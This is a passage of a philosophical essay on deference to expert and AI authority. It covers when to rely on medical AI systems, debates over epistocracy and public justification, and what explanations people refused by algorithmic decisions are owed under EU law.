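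Lange also says that AI systems give none of the signs, such as hesitation, that reveal a human expert's doubts, but some of the systems that Berger and colleagues studied gave a confidence level or a probability with their advice. A layperson would still need evidence that the system is right more often when it reports more confidence.

### Lange's four conditions

Lange proposes that users defer to a reliable system by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds. He presents this as a total evidence view, though when none of the conditions holds, the user accepts the answer much as a pre-emptionist would. The proposal helps people decide when to stop deferring, provided they can recognise the conditions.

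**The question falls outside what the system was validated on.** A board member can compare the ages of the patients in the trial with those of the hospital's patients and read the name on a scanner, but she cannot tell which other differences matter. She needs a written list of the patients, machines and conditions the tests covered, with a rule that anything else goes to a radiologist.

**There is evidence of bias or recurring error.** The accountant on the board can read a table of mistakes by age and sex, if someone keeps one, but interpreting it is harder. A system that is still 95 per cent accurate will make eight or more mistakes in about one batch of 100 scans in eight, so one bad batch is weak evidence that its accuracy has fallen. Someone with statistical training should decide in advance how many errors will trigger a review. A patient cannot apply this condition because she sees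 only her own result.

**A comparably reliable authority disagrees.** Anyone can see when a radiologist's report contradicts the system's. It is harder to tell whether the radiologist is comparably reliable, though Goldman's five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts give some help. Lackey argues that pre-emption offers no guidance here, because if each authority replaces all of a person's own reasons, she has none left for choosing between them. Lange's rule is only that she should withhold deference, but the hospital still has to treat the patient, so it should name the person who will break the tie.

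**The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.** Non-experts have the most to contribute here. A patient who has lost part of her left lung knows that something is wrong with a report that describes two complete lungs. In other cases, she has to know what information the system receives to judge whether this condition is met. She may also not know whether a fact, such as an infection she had last month, is relevant. In that case she has a good reason to ask a doctor, but not to reject the report herself.

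Lange expects few current systems to meet his standards easily, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical tests. His conditions also give people a reason to keep up their own skills, since a doctor who has stopped reading scans will be slower to notice that something is wrong.

### What the overseer needs in advance

If the board asks doctors to treat the system's mark as advice, it can start with fairly modest evidence, because the doctors can still catch some mistakes. If doctors must follow the mark unless one of Lange's conditions applies, they also need the lists, thresholds and second readers that make the conditions usable. If they must always follow it, nobody will correct the system's mistakes in individual cases, so the board has to know beforehand how the system performs on every important kind of case.

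A system's average accuracy does not show where it is weak. Suppose it is right on 930 of 950 ordinary scans and on 20 of 50 scans from patients who have had lung surgery, for an overall accuracy of 95 per cent. If the hospital sends the 50 unusual scans to a radiologist who gets 45 of them right, overall accuracy rises to 97.5 per cent. A board that allows such exceptions can work around this weakness if it finds it after the system is in use, but a board that forbids them needs to see the accuracy for each group before it votes.

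Complete deference is also harder to reverse. Lackey warns that people who rely wholly on an authority stop gathering their own evidence and have little to fall back on if they later reject that authority. A hospital whose radiologists no longer read chest scans would be in that position, as would a laboratory that had handed all its safety research to AI systems. Before agreeing, the board should ask who will keep reading some of the scans and how the hospital would manage if it had to switch the system off.

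The board has to keep its own reasons for trusting the system. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points to a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing what it says on its authority. The tension eases if pre-emption covers only first-order reasons, such as a doctor's opinion of a pale patch, and not second-order reasons, such as the trial results and the error log. If the system's outputs replaced the second-order reasons as well, the board would have no grounds for deferring to the system and no way to notice that it should stop deferring.

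## Whether authority based on knowledge must be acceptable to those under it

Doctors can sometimes override the hospital's scan-reading system, and the board can vote against it, but a patient with no other hospital within reach can do neither. A citizen is in an even weaker position, because the state will enforce its laws against her whether or not she trusts the people who made them. In the *Statesman*, Plato's visitor defends rulers who impose good laws on unwilling citizens. Philosophers now use the term "epistocracy" for rule by those who know best. David Estlund introduced the term while arguing against such rule.

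### What Estlund grants and what he denies

In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) denies that political expertise entitles anyone to rule. "They might be correct, but what makes them boss?" he asks. He assumes that some political decisions are better than others, that some citizens know better than the rest which ones these are, even on moral questions, and that these citizens would do what they thought best for everyone. His argument therefore doesn't rely on the usual objections to rule by experts, which are that politics has no experts or that experts in power would look after themselves.

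His own answer is a condition he calls qualified acceptability, which requires political power to be justifiable in terms that no qualified point of view rejects. He does not define "qualified", but he says that a mistaken objection can still be qualified and that an objection does not qualify just because somebody holds it. For example, a man cannot block a constitution by objecting that it does not make him king or that it gives too much power to the fairies.

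Suppose someone proposes that the pope should govern because of his superior moral knowledge. Estlund thinks a person could reject this claim without being crazy or vicious, even if the pope really had the knowledge. That person's objection would count as qualified, so the pope's knowledge could not justify his power over them. Estlund turns this into a rule against invidious comparisons, meaning appeals to some citizens' superior wisdom. He says the rule is a premise and that he is not arguing for it.

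Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik make the stronger claim that nobody has expert authority unless the public regards them as an expert. Watson rejects this claim in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (2025). Estlund's argument does not depend on it, because on his account the pope may know best and still have no right to rule.

Aristotle objected to rule by a wise few on the ground that a larger group that includes them may decide better than they would alone. This objection does not depend on whether their rule is acceptable to those under it. Estlund illustrates it with a college entrance test. The best candidate would score higher if she worked with the next few best, even though adding them lowers the group's average ability. But the objection does not show that everyone should vote, because the wise could listen to the public discussion and then vote among themselves.

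### Mill's extra votes

John Stuart Mill's scheme of extra votes for the educated still gives everyone at least one vote, so it keeps the benefit of many participants while favouring knowledge. It also avoids having to decide who is wise, since it is much easier to find out who has a degree. Mill did not want the most numerous class to be able to control politics without giving reasons to anyone else. He also wanted political institutions to reflect his view that some opinions are worth more than others.

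Mill expected people with one vote to accept that others had more, as long as the extra influence rested on grounds that each of them "can comprehend" and see to be just. He thought a privilege open to anyone who met its conditions need not offend anybody's sense of justice. In the rest of life, he wrote, a person who feels that someone else understands a subject better expects the other's opinion to count for more. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a shopkeeper who lets her partner handle the accounts has chosen to trust him on one subject and can change her mind. A citizen with one vote did not choose the graduates who have more votes than she does, and their extra votes count on every subject.

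Estlund accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that no one with a qualified point of view could deny that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely. He argues that people can still reasonably doubt that giving educated citizens more votes would improve government, because the educated may differ from everyone else in other ways that make them worse at ruling. He calls this the demographic objection.

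For example, suppose that people without much education choose the better of two policies 55 per cent of the time, and that education raises anyone's chance of doing so by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the people who get an education in this country tend to share a prejudice that lowers their chance by 15 points. They will be right only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if they had not been educated. Education has helped them, but giving them extra votes would still make the country's decisions worse.

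A defender of Mill could correct for this by giving the extra votes to a sample of the educated that matches the whole population in race, class and gender. If the sample had too few members of some religion, the defender could correct that too. But a critic might suspect that the sample still contains too many racists, which nobody could realistically test. Estlund calls such traits latent. Another critic might suspect that some damaging trait goes along with education without having a particular one in mind. Estlund calls such a trait conjectural, and he thinks that even this suspicion is often qualified, given how earlier arrangements that privileged some citizens have worked out.

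His main evidence is the literacy tests that officials in the American South once used to keep black citizens from voting. He imagines correcting a test's results for race, class and gender, then giving double votes to those in the corrected sample. The scheme still seems objectionable to him, and the best explanation he can find is that some unknown bias may remain. He admits that he has no further argument. People may dislike the scheme simply because it treats citizens unequally, in which case their dislike is not evidence that conjectural objections count.

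Yuval Eylon has asked Estlund whether the same suspicion would defeat majority rule, since people who vote together may also share a hidden bias. Estlund replies that majority rule does not single out any group as wiser, so its defenders need only show that it does better than choosing laws at random. He is not sure whether people could reasonably disagree even about that. He also says his theory describes a democracy whose voters care more about the common good than voters do now. It is therefore unclear whether any existing democracy passes his test.

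The demographic objection also counts against giving more influence to groups that many democrats would like to favour. Someone might argue that victims of injustice should have more influence because they understand justice best. Estlund answers that people can reasonably wonder whether being a victim also does damage that outweighs the insight. He does not claim to have shown that everyone should have an equal vote, and he is unsure whether to reject the greater voting power of legislators and judges.

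### Keeping power from the incompetent

Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, accepts qualified acceptability but still wants to restrict the vote. He argues that if a jury ignored the evidence and convicted a defendant, enforcing the verdict would be unjust even if it happened to be correct. From such cases he draws the competence principle, under which nobody may take away a person's life, liberty or property by force, or seriously change her prospects, through a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people. Elections can have all these effects, so he concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate.

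Brennan thinks his argument avoids Estlund's question about what makes experts boss, because he claims only that incompetent people should not rule, not that experts should. But once the state excludes some people from voting, the remaining voters rule over them, and someone who has lost her vote can still ask why those people should decide for her. Brennan in effect concedes this when he grants, for the sake of argument, that a voter examination similar to a driving test would violate qualified acceptability.

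One of his own examples shows why people could reasonably object to the examination. Sally knows nothing about the candidates, but she knows that her sister, who is clever and reasonable, has good credentials and supports one of them. This may make Sally a competent voter, but she would fail an examination on the candidates. A test of first-order knowledge therefore excludes people who have chosen well whom to trust, even though most voters have to rely on others for much of what they know about politics.

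Brennan then argues that the examination would be less unjust than universal suffrage. Most democracies have a minimum voting age, which excludes some competent seventeen-year-olds and admits some incompetent adults. He thinks a good examination would be about as unjust as this age limit, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent. Estlund had noticed that excluding children was a difficulty for his view, but said he lacked space to discuss it.

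The comparison with a voting age is not very convincing, because everyone who lives long enough reaches voting age, whereas some people would fail an examination all their lives. Brennan replies that almost anyone could qualify with enough effort, but the effort would be much greater for someone who left school at fourteen. He also accepts that a governing party might use the examination to exclude its opponents, and that nobody knows whether the results would be better. He therefore suggests a small trial, perhaps in one American state.

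Brennan's objection to democracy creates a further problem for Estlund. If a qualified person can demand competent decisions, she can reject universal suffrage, and another qualified person can reject the examination. Estlund's condition of qualified acceptability then rules out both systems. Since a country has to have some system, people would need a way to decide which objections are weightier, and the condition does not include one.

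### Objections to epistocracy that do not rely on acceptability

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that qualified acceptability does not block every form of epistocracy, and gives another reason why experts should not always rule. Different procedures may make different options available. Suppose experts choose the best of three policies worth 5, 6 and 7, while an elected assembly chooses the second best of three worth 8, 9 and 10. The assembly has chosen less well from its options, but its policy is worth 9 and the experts' policy is worth 7.

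Lippert-Rasmussen presents this as a possibility, and it could happen through cooperation. A plan to trace the contacts of infected people works only if they answer questions honestly, and they may do so for officials they helped elect but not for a committee they never accepted. Acceptance would then matter because it affects what the government can achieve, whether or not anyone has a moral right to it. Aristotle had a similar practical worry that some arrangements make too many enemies.

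Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, starts from the benefit of obeying an expert. If a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board cannot treat him but can tell you what to do, you should follow the doctor's orders because this is the best way to save the passenger. The doctor's authority makes up for your lack of skill, but only if you can tell who the doctor is. Viehoff concludes that expertise gives someone authority over you only if you can identify the expert more reliably than you can judge the matter yourself.

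That condition is slightly too strong. Suppose a woman is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, an expert on 90 per cent, and a pretender on 50 per cent. If she picks the expert 60 per cent of the time and the pretender otherwise, she will be right 74 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). She gains by deferring even though she is worse at picking experts than at answering the questions. But if the pretender were always wrong, she would have to pick the expert more than about 78 per cent of the time (0.7 ÷ 0.9) to gain. How good she must be at recognising experts depends on how often the pretenders are wrong.

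Political authority has to cover most of the population, so Viehoff also requires most citizens to identify the same expert, which he doubts they can do. Laws settle what people must do all things considered, so a political expert would have to know how to weigh things like health and liberty against each other. Anyone can judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit, but a citizen can check a supposed moral expert's past judgements only against her own considered moral views, and people with different views will choose different experts. Impartiality is easier to recognise, but too many people are impartial for citizens to single out one ruler that way.

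Citizens might agree on whom to obey if they followed a visible mark of expertise without knowing that it indicated expertise, much as children obey their parents. Plato's myth of the metals would work like this if the people with gold in their souls really were the best rulers. Viehoff objects that ambitious people would acquire the mark without the expertise. Citizens who did not know why the mark mattered could not tell when it had stopped indicating expertise.

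Viehoff reaches a conclusion close to the epistemic reading of the acceptance constraint without claiming that people have a right to acceptable reasons. In his view, slaveholders could not justify their power by their superior knowledge unless the slaves could reliably recognise that knowledge. But his argument allows more than Estlund's. If an office already has authority for another reason, such as a fair election, voters may fill it with the person who knows most, even if many people who must obey her cannot tell that she does.

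His argument is also weaker against experts with a narrow task. Viehoff accepts that a government's chief scientist may have authority over how citizens limit the spread of a disease, if they have a democratically imposed duty to limit it. Anne Jeffrey similarly defends a limited epistocracy, in which institutions with specialist knowledge decide questions in their own fields but must leave citizens several options. On these views, citizens still have to decide which scientists to believe, even though they need not agree on a moral expert.

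### Whether the requirement passes its own test

David Enoch complains that Estlund gives little positive argument for qualified acceptability. Estlund agrees, but replies that every argument has to start somewhere. The support he does offer comes from John Rawls, who presented a similar principle as an extension of religious toleration. It seems wrong to coerce people who hold reasonable and conscientious views for reasons they cannot accept, given what they believe.

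Suppose Ruth, who is thoughtful and honest, thinks a law is legitimate whenever it is correct, and she rejects qualified acceptability. If her point of view is qualified, the principle fails its own test because she rejects it, and nobody may use it to decide who should hold power. If her point of view is not qualified, the principle survives, but only because its defenders have excluded someone for disagreeing with it. Ruth could fairly complain that the principle now requires acceptability only to people who already agree with its defenders.

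A defender might say the principle need not pass its own test, because it is a standard for judging justifications and not part of any justification. This exemption is hard to defend because the principle affects who gets power. It excludes the rulers Ruth prefers, and she could claim the same exemption for her own principle, that those who know best should rule.

It may be better to argue from what Ruth already believes. Someone could ask how she would feel if a rival group, as sure of its doctrine as she is of hers, took power and imposed laws she had good reason to reject. If she objected both that the group was wrong and that it had no business ruling her on the basis of its doctrine, she would be accepting something like qualified acceptability when others rule her, and she would need a reason not to extend it to them. But if she objected only that the group was wrong, her position would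 be consistent, and the comparison would give her no reason to change it.

Ruth might still agree to a truce if she feared that her side would lose. That would give her a reason to support the truce while she was afraid, but not to think it just. So qualified acceptability probably rests on a moral claim that some thoughtful people will go on rejecting. This does not make the claim false, since people dispute many true principles. But its defenders cannot promise to justify every use of power in terms that all thoughtful people accept, because some of those people will reject the defenders' own principle.

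They might answer that when people disagree, it is safest for nobody to use power over anyone else. But inaction can also do serious harm. If a government imposes no restrictions during an epidemic, it leaves people exposed to infection by their neighbours, and many would reject that arrangement too.

### Facts that only experts can verify

Disputes about power often depend on facts as well as morals. In *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, Bellolio (2025) retells Yuval Noah Harari's example of the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which a Roman emperor supposedly gave the popes power over the western empire. The popes' claim to rule relied on a moral premise, that people should respect ancient decrees, and a factual premise, that Constantine had issued this one. Scholars later showed that someone at the papal court had forged the decree in the eighth century, so the argument failed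 even for people who still respected ancient decrees.

Supporters of public justification have mostly applied their standard to the moral premises behind coercive laws. Harry Brighouse, for example, argues that changing our moral beliefs changes who we are in a way that changing our factual beliefs does not. Bellolio disagrees, because people's views on subjects such as climate change now signal which group they belong to. He also borrows a case from the philosopher Klemens Kappel, in which two people who share values disagree about a policy only because they disagree about one fact. Whoever settles that fact settles the policy, so Bellolio sees no reason to demand a justification for moral premises but not for factual ones.

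Most citizens cannot check many of these facts. In *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?*, Reid (2024) takes an example from Donahue, who imagines a state that defends a law by saying that computer models show it will improve environmental health. Most people could repeat this claim without being able to explain the models. Reid argues that theories of public justification have no good way to deal with such claims.

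Reid discusses the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), an American law that stops health insurers from turning away people who are already ill. Whether premiums then stay affordable depends partly on how many healthy people also buy insurance, which experts have to estimate with mathematical models. Kogelmann and Stich, whom Reid cites, point out that very few people understand the modelling behind the law. If every citizen has to assess the factual basis of a law for herself, this fairly mainstream policy is illegitimate, as are most others that depend on technical evidence.

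Suppose instead that a claim can support a law even though almost nobody understands it. Anyone who rejects the claim may then be called unreasonable, even if she only failed to follow mathematics she never had a realistic chance to learn. In practice, citizens would have to defer to experts uncritically. To avoid this, a theorist could count most factual disagreements as reasonable, but then almost any factual claim would be admissible and the theory would give little guidance on which ones to act on. Reid concludes that existing theories tend towards one of these two results, while most people want something in between, a policy that experts guide but do not dictate.

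The COVID-19 pandemic made the middle position especially hard to find. Governments closed schools and told people to stay at home while experts disagreed and often changed their minds. Reid thinks people could reasonably dispute how fast the virus was spreading or how well social distancing worked, but could not reasonably accept Donald Trump's suggestion that getting sunlight inside the body might treat the disease. Ruling out such obvious mistakes still left nearly every important question open.

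The models also depended on assumptions about how people would behave, such as how many would obey an order to stay at home. These came partly from the social sciences, where Reid thinks researchers are less committed to a common scientific method. To use Bellolio's example, even a perfect model could not have determined how to weigh the life of a ninety-year-old against a year of schooling for a generation of children. A citizen could therefore accept every figure from the epidemiologists and still reject the policy. British ministers often said that they were "following the science", and Reid notes the charge that this took a political choice out of political debate.

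### The regress of reasons to trust

A citizen who cannot check a model may still have reasons to trust the people who built it. Reid points out that this does not solve the problem, because reasonable citizens can also disagree about what makes a source trustworthy. For the law to be acceptable to them, the reasons for deferring must also be acceptable to them.

Suppose a government closes a woman's restaurant during an epidemic, saying that the closure will save lives. When she asks how it knows, an official says that the leading epidemiologists agree. She asks why she should believe them, and he says that they hold posts at good universities and publish in journals where other scientists check their work. She then asks why she should trust the universities and journals. His argument is circular if he answers that leading scientists respect them, and if he answers that they are simply reliable,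 he is asserting what she doubts.

The official's questions can end without circular reasoning if they lead to something she already believes or can see for herself. For example, she may know that the same team's forecasts of hospital patient numbers were roughly right in the last two epidemics. But she is least likely to have such evidence when a disease is new. Reid thinks Elizabeth Anderson's criteria for choosing experts also work much less well in that case than in climate science, where most experts have agreed for years.

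The answer may also come too late for the restaurant owner, who has to close now and will learn only in the spring whether the forecast was right. A government could reduce this problem by publishing its forecasts in advance and letting the restriction lapse unless the legislature renews it after seeing the results. She would still have to obey for some months without a reason she accepts, but the decision to renew the restriction could rest partly on evidence she can check.

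Reid considers asking more of citizens, such as watching for overconfidence in their own opinions or, as Melissa Lane proposes, questioning experts directly. Questioning experts might well satisfy the restaurant owner. But Reid expects few people to meet such demanding standards during a pandemic. A theory that excluded everyone else would lose much of its appeal, since public justification is supposed to include anyone who reasons well enough.

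### Improved citizens and actual ones

Theorists of public justification could reply that a law needs only the agreement of idealised citizens, like the improved version of the hospital's accountant. According to Reid, these theorists disagree about how much to idealise citizens. Some, such as Gerald Gaus, imagine people much like real ones, who avoid serious errors of reasoning and do not mislead others. Others, such as Rawls, imagine citizens who share more demanding standards of evidence and more political values.

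Suppose Tom rejects a vaccine's safety figures because everybody he has trusted since childhood rejects them. If a theorist corrects only Tom's logic, the improved Tom still trusts the same people and rejects the figures. If the theorist also makes him trust the scientific institutions that produced the figures, the improved Tom accepts them, but only because the theorist has added the belief that the real Tom lacks. Telling the real Tom that the law is justified to him because the improved Tom would accept it no longer addresses the real Tom. Slight idealisation therefore leads to the permissive side of Reid's dilemma, and heavy idealisation to the side on which people must defer.

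Reid looks for a moderate standard based on what people can reasonably be expected to find out. If a man wants the government to buy a drug because of an article he could have exposed as a hoax in ten minutes, others need not take his proposal seriously. But it would be harsh to dismiss someone because she did not understand a concept taught only in graduate school. Public justification is also supposed to leave citizens time for their families, jobs and friendships.

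But the same ten minutes can be much harder on one person than on another. Reid describes a philosopher named Watson, who grew up in a religious community that rejected evolution. Watson came to accept it only after a concerted effort to find opposing views and an unusual willingness to admit he might be wrong. In some communities, a person who accepts the scientific view may also lose friends. Bellolio, following Neil Levy, calls people like Tom epistemically unlucky rather than unreasonable. Like other people, they defer to those who seem knowledgeable and well disposed towards them, but they have ended up trusting the wrong people.

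Bellolio says that people like Tom are owed a justification for the facts behind the laws that coerce them, though he does not conclude that policy should follow Tom's beliefs or that schools should teach creationism. He leaves open what that justification should consist of, so he does not escape Reid's dilemma. It is reasonable to demand that officials explain the figures to Tom and answer his questions, but if the law is justified only when he also has sufficient reason to accept the figures, officials may do all this and still fail to justify it.

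### Science as common ground

The most promising reply is that citizens who disagree about particular facts may still share a method for settling them. Rawls allowed public justifications to use the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel argued in 2016 that he had not explained why science should have this privilege, and other philosophers have since tried to explain it.

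In earlier work that Reid cites, Bellolio argued that nearly everyone recognises the basic principles of reasoning and rules of evidence that scientists use. His later paper contains some support for this. Many creationists and opponents of vaccines think science is on their side, and they present what they take to be evidence. An official can therefore argue with them about whether a study had a control group without first persuading them that control groups matter. But people who agree on a method can still disagree about who has applied it properly, and a person without training often cannot tell.

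Kappel's own defence, published in 2021, does not depend on a shared method. As Reid explains it, people sometimes have to rely on the testimony of others, and when they do, they should use the most reliable sources they have. On a range of questions, these are well-functioning scientific institutions. A factual claim relevant to policy therefore belongs to public reason if and only if the scientific experts in those institutions agree on it. Kappel knows that some reasonable people will deny that science is the most reliable source. He would rely on it anyway, which is why he calls his defence "dogmatic". His grounds are that doing so does not conflict with the values behind public justification.

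Almost everyone could accept the first two steps, including Tom, who relies on the people he considers most reliable. The dispute is then about whether particular institutions are reliable and well-functioning. This is still hard for a non-expert to judge, but she can investigate parts of it, such as who pays for the research and whether the institution publishes its failed predictions. If Tom is still unpersuaded, Kappel would let the law go ahead without his agreement. Public justification then requires only that the state use the best available source and let people examine it, which is easier to meet than a requirement that they accept what the source reports.

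Kappel's rule works best where scientists have reached a stable consensus, as they have on the human causes of climate change. In the first months of a pandemic, very few claims would meet the rule, and governments have to act on some that would not. An official who follows the rule then would have to tell the restaurant owner that scientists do not agree on how many lives the closure will save, and that the government has decided the risk justifies the closure. The owner can dispute that decision without knowing any epidemiology.

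## What people affected by an AI decision are owed

The restaurant owner can at least argue with the official who closed her business, but people turned down by a computer may find nobody who can tell them why. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, recall a sketch from the comedy show *Little Britain* in which an official types in a claimant's details, waits a moment and announces, "Computer says no." They think it would be even more absurd if she turned her screen round to show the claimant the algorithm.

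Researchers use "opacity" for the difficulty of understanding how or why an AI system reached its output. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that engineers can see every calculation in a large neural network, but there are too many to survey, and a single one means little to a human. Researchers in explainable AI build tools to reduce this opacity. But an "explanation" can be any of at least four things, and each requires the person who receives it to believe something different.

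### Four explanations of one refused loan

Suppose Nadia, a delivery driver, asks her bank for an £8,000 loan to replace her van. The bank's system estimates each applicant's chance of failing to repay and refuses anyone above 8 per cent. It puts Nadia at 12 per cent.

The bank might explain to Nadia that the system compares each applicant's income, debts and payment history with the records of past borrowers, and that the bank tests it every year. She has to trust this description of how the system works, and she cannot learn from it what counted against her, because the bank could have written it before she applied.

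The bank might instead explain why the system gave this output. One popular method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a shared bill. In a simplified version, suppose the system's estimate for a typical applicant is 5 per cent. When an analyst enters Nadia's debts, the estimate rises to 9, and when he adds a payment she missed last year, it rises to 12. If he enters the missed payment first, the estimate rises to 6, and then the debts raise it to 12. The debts add 4 or 6 points, depending on the order, and the missed payment adds 3 or 1. SHAP averages these amounts and attributes 5 points to the debts and 2 to the missed payment.

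Another method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex one around Nadia's case and reports what the simple model relied on. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) compare this to a straight line that touches a curve. The line may match the curve at one point but cannot match it everywhere, so the next applicant will get a different simple model. Babic et al. regard both methods as rationalisation after the fact. To accept either explanation, Nadia has to believe, without being able to check, that a simplified account fits the real system in her case.

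A counterfactual explanation shows Nadia what change would have altered the output. Without her debts, the system would have put her at 6 per cent and the bank would have lent her the money. Without the missed payment, it would have put her at 9 per cent and the bank would still have refused. This is more useful to her than SHAP's figures, which might have led her to expect 7 per cent after clearing her debts. But to rely on it, she has to believe that the bank will still use the same rule once she has paid off her debts.

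Pamuk adds in *Beyond Transparency* that people have to take a counterfactual "on authority", because they can act on it or ignore it but cannot examine it. There are usually several counterfactuals to choose from. Nadia might have qualified by asking for less money or finding a guarantor, and whoever decides which to mention influences what she does next. Pamuk also imagines a case with higher stakes, in which parents learn from a child-protection system that they must move house or get mental health treatment if they want to keep their child.

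Finally, the bank might explain why it uses the system. Perhaps the system predicts repayment better than the bank's staff did, which lets the bank lend to more people. To accept this explanation, Nadia has to believe the bank's figures and also a moral claim, that the bank may fairly refuse her because people with similar records failed to repay. She can dispute the moral claim without knowing any statistics. But the explanation can't show her whether the bank made a mistake in her case, such as confusing her with another customer.

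### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Nadia some of these explanations if she lives in the EU. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, as well as its significance and likely consequences for her.

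Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice answered in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) reports that the Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works, and held that the right's main purpose is to let people contest decisions.

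According to the judgment, the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The Court thought it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

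A counterfactual may therefore satisfy the law, despite Pamuk's objection. It is less clear that a LIME explanation would, because the bank never applied LIME's simple model to anyone. The Court did not require the bank to explain why it uses the system at all.

The GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But Metikoš and van Domselaar note that most AI tools in courts only assist judges, so the right doesn't cover them. One such tool, OxRec, predicts whether prisoners in Sweden will reoffend.

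When a person makes a decision with the help of AI, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles anyone significantly affected to a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. It usually would not cover a system that reads chest scans, because the Act classes medical devices as high-risk under a different provision.

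Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, but not Article 86.

### Whether public reason requires explainable systems

Metikoš and van Domselaar observe that neither law explains why people should be able to contest these decisions. In 2021, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure offered a justification based on the idea that power over people must rest on reasons they can accept. Da Silva's *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Maclure as wanting organisations to be "legally obliged to demonstrate the capacity to explain and justify" algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

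The usual objection is that human minds are opaque too, since doctors and loan officers often cannot say what really led them to a decision. Maclure answers that institutions make up for this. Courts hold hearings, agencies review their own decisions, and both give reasons that others can examine. Maclure thinks nothing similar exists for opaque AI.

Another reply to the objection, from *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, is that people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards. If a loan officer tells Nadia that he refused her because of her debts, he will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant with similar debts the same way, whereas a SHAP report puts no such pressure on the system it explains.

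Da Silva thinks Maclure's argument can mean two things. If it means that people must know how a system reached its output, it asks for something public reason has never demanded of medicine, where doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. A new medical tool may have to go through clinical trials, ethics review, a regulator's safety review and decisions about public funding. At each stage somebody has to give reasons and others can challenge them, so the institutions that Maclure finds missing already exist. If Maclure means only that somebody must give good reasons for permitting the system, the critics of explainability already agree.

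Da Silva imagines a medical tool that has performed very well for years on many kinds of patients, although a SHAP analysis gives an odd account of which inputs mattered. He would investigate the oddity but keep using the tool. He defends this approach at least for lower-risk systems, and also wants stricter evidence and regular outside audits.

His reply works well for the hospital's scan-reading system. Patients mainly want their scans read correctly, and a missed tumour usually becomes apparent later, so a regulator can learn how often the system misses one. But if the bank refuses Nadia, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid, so the bank's records show which loans went bad but not which refusals were mistakes. The evidence for permitting the bank's system is therefore weakest for the people it turned down, and their complaints are one of the few ways to discover a wrongful refusal.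 To complain effectively, they need to know something about why the bank refused them. Maclure's demand is therefore more convincing for decisions like this one, where later events don't reveal a mistake.

### Trusting a system that nobody understands

Babic and colleagues propose that people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody understands it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the action was right. An appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the judgment are sound, not what really moved the trial judge. Similarly, they think people affected by an algorithm are owed a moral justification rather than a description of how it works.

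In one example, a simple, fully transparent algorithm gives patients their places in a queue for organs. It weighs all the right factors, but it also gives lower priority to anyone who drives a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm makes people trust it less. In another example, an algorithm puts fifty older and sicker white patients ahead of fifty younger and healthier black patients. An outsider doesn't need to know how the algorithm produced this result to see that it needs defending.

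The comparison with an appeal court also reveals a weakness in the proposal. The appeal judge reads the trial judge's reasons for the verdict on a particular defendant. A bank that defends only its general policy hasn't given Nadia reasons for its decision about her. Even a fair policy can lead to the wrong decision about her, for example if another customer's missed payment is on her file.

Pamuk also prefers reasons for the whole system, because the public can use them to challenge the government. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams in the United Kingdom, officials used an algorithm to predict students' A-level grades, which help decide university places. The algorithm relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

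The government explained that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. People understood this reason and rejected it. After protests, the head of the examinations regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. The algorithm was not a machine-learning system, but the case shows that people can judge a system's purpose without following its calculations.

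Technical openness had a less clear result in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods. The system's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, but other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions and thought these would have had more effect if staff had trusted the system more. A parent who wanted to know whether the system was fair would have had to choose which experts to believe. Pamuk blames this on relying on transparency alone, which gives power to the experts who can interpret what an agency discloses.

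Still, a student whose school had entered the wrong past results would have needed to know more than the government's purpose. Nadia likewise needs to know which facts about her the bank used and which of them were decisive, so she can correct an error. She also needs to know why the bank uses the system, so she can object to the bank's policy even if her file is accurate.

### Why accuracy is not enough

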